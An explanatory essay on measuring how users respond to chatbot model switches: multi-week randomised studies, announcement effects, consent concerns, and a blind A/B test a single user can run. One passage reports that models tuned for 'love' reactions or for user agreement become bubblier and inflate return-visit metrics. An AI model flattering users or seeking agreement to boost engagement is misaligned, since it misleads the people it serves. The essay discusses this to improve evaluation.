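Two sessions can't show what a model is like after months of use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to warmer or colder versions of one model and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month people became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warmer versions. Testing only one session would have overstated how engaging warmth is in the long run and missed the growing attachment.

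Those participants were also new to the model. To study people with a long history of using one, a company could switch some of its product's users, chosen at random, to a different model. Some companies already randomise updates. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), every update went to a random group of users while others kept the current model.

To find out what causes complaints, the company could randomise the announcement as well as the model. The percentages below are invented and show how many users in each group complain:

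| | Told nothing | Told that the model has been updated |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old model | 1% | 2% |
| Gets the new model | 3% | 5% |

Here the announcement alone adds one percentage point and the new model alone adds two. Together they add four, which suggests that an announcement makes people more sensitive to a real change. All four groups used the old model first, so familiarity with it can't explain the differences between the groups.

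The company would need to measure more than its usual statistics. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a live test with at least a million prompts per version. The version trained hardest to earn "love" reactions got 28% more of them, and its tone became noticeably bubblier.

User return rates can have a similar bias. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations with a mental health chatbot. Choosing replies solely to make users agree with the chatbot increased predicted return visits by 95% as much as choosing them for a balanced mix of goals. A company that wants to know whether a new model is more candid therefore needs coders to read conversations, with the users' permission.

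Another option is to switch each user back and forth between conditions, so that each person serves as their own control and the study needs fewer people. *MemUse* (2026) randomly rotated each user through several memory conditions, over an average of 47 sessions in four months. But this design can't measure what it is like to lose a model, because users get the old one back every few days.

Randomised switches also raise questions of consent. Zhu and colleagues asked users' permission to use their data for research, but relied on the chatbot's terms of service to assign them to versions. Many people would not expect those terms to cover replacing a model they confide in. The company could instead invite volunteers who agree to three months of unannounced changes and can return to the old model at any time. But the most attached users, whom the study most needs, might refuse.

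### A test for one person

A user who only wants to know whether they can tell A from B themselves can find out in an evening:

1. They take 30 messages from their own chat history, choosing them at random so as not to favour either model.
2. A short script, which either model can write, sends each message to both models with the same settings and deletes any mention of the models' names.
3. The script shows both models' answers to ten of the messages, under the headings A and B, as examples.
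4. For each of the other 20 messages, it picks one of the two answers at random, shows it as X and saves the key in a file.
5. The user writes down "A" or "B" for all 20 and only then opens the file.

In 20 trials, someone who is guessing will get 15 or more right about 2% of the time and 14 or more about 6% of the time, so a score of 14 is less convincing. The user should decide on 20 trials in advance, because anyone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good is much more likely to pass by luck.

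A user who fails the test may still be able to tell the models apart. Someone who is right three times out of four in the long run will get at least 15 right in only about 62% of such tests, while someone who is right nine times out of ten will almost always pass.

If the user's impression is about the app rather than the API, a friend can copy the answers from the app instead. To test whether A is warmer, the script can show both models' answers to 20 more messages, with each pair in random order, and the user picks the warmer answer each time. If the user were only guessing, there would be about a 4% chance of picking the same model at least 15 times. For candour, the messages should be about things the user knows well enough to catch a false or evasive answer.

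The user can even look for a label effect in their own judgements. Coenen, Hartmann and Büttner (2026), in *A novel provocation protocol to identify nocebo effects in clinical practice*, did something similar with a man who believed that tiny amounts of alcohol made him ill. They put alcohol or water on his skin in five sessions, having warned him that some of the information might be false. These were his average symptoms on a scale from 0 to 10:

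| | Told it was alcohol | Told nothing | Told it was water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 5.3 | 2.8 | – |
| Water | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

In Coenen and colleagues' experiment, alcohol and water had nearly the same effect when the participant didn't know which he was getting. Water had a stronger effect when he thought it was alcohol, even though he knew he might be misled. For a chatbot, the script could label answers with model names that are wrong half the time, and the user could rate the answers and compare the average rating for each name. Coenen and colleagues tested each combination only once and always started with water, so the order may explain part of their result. A script can easily avoid this by shuffling dozens of answers.
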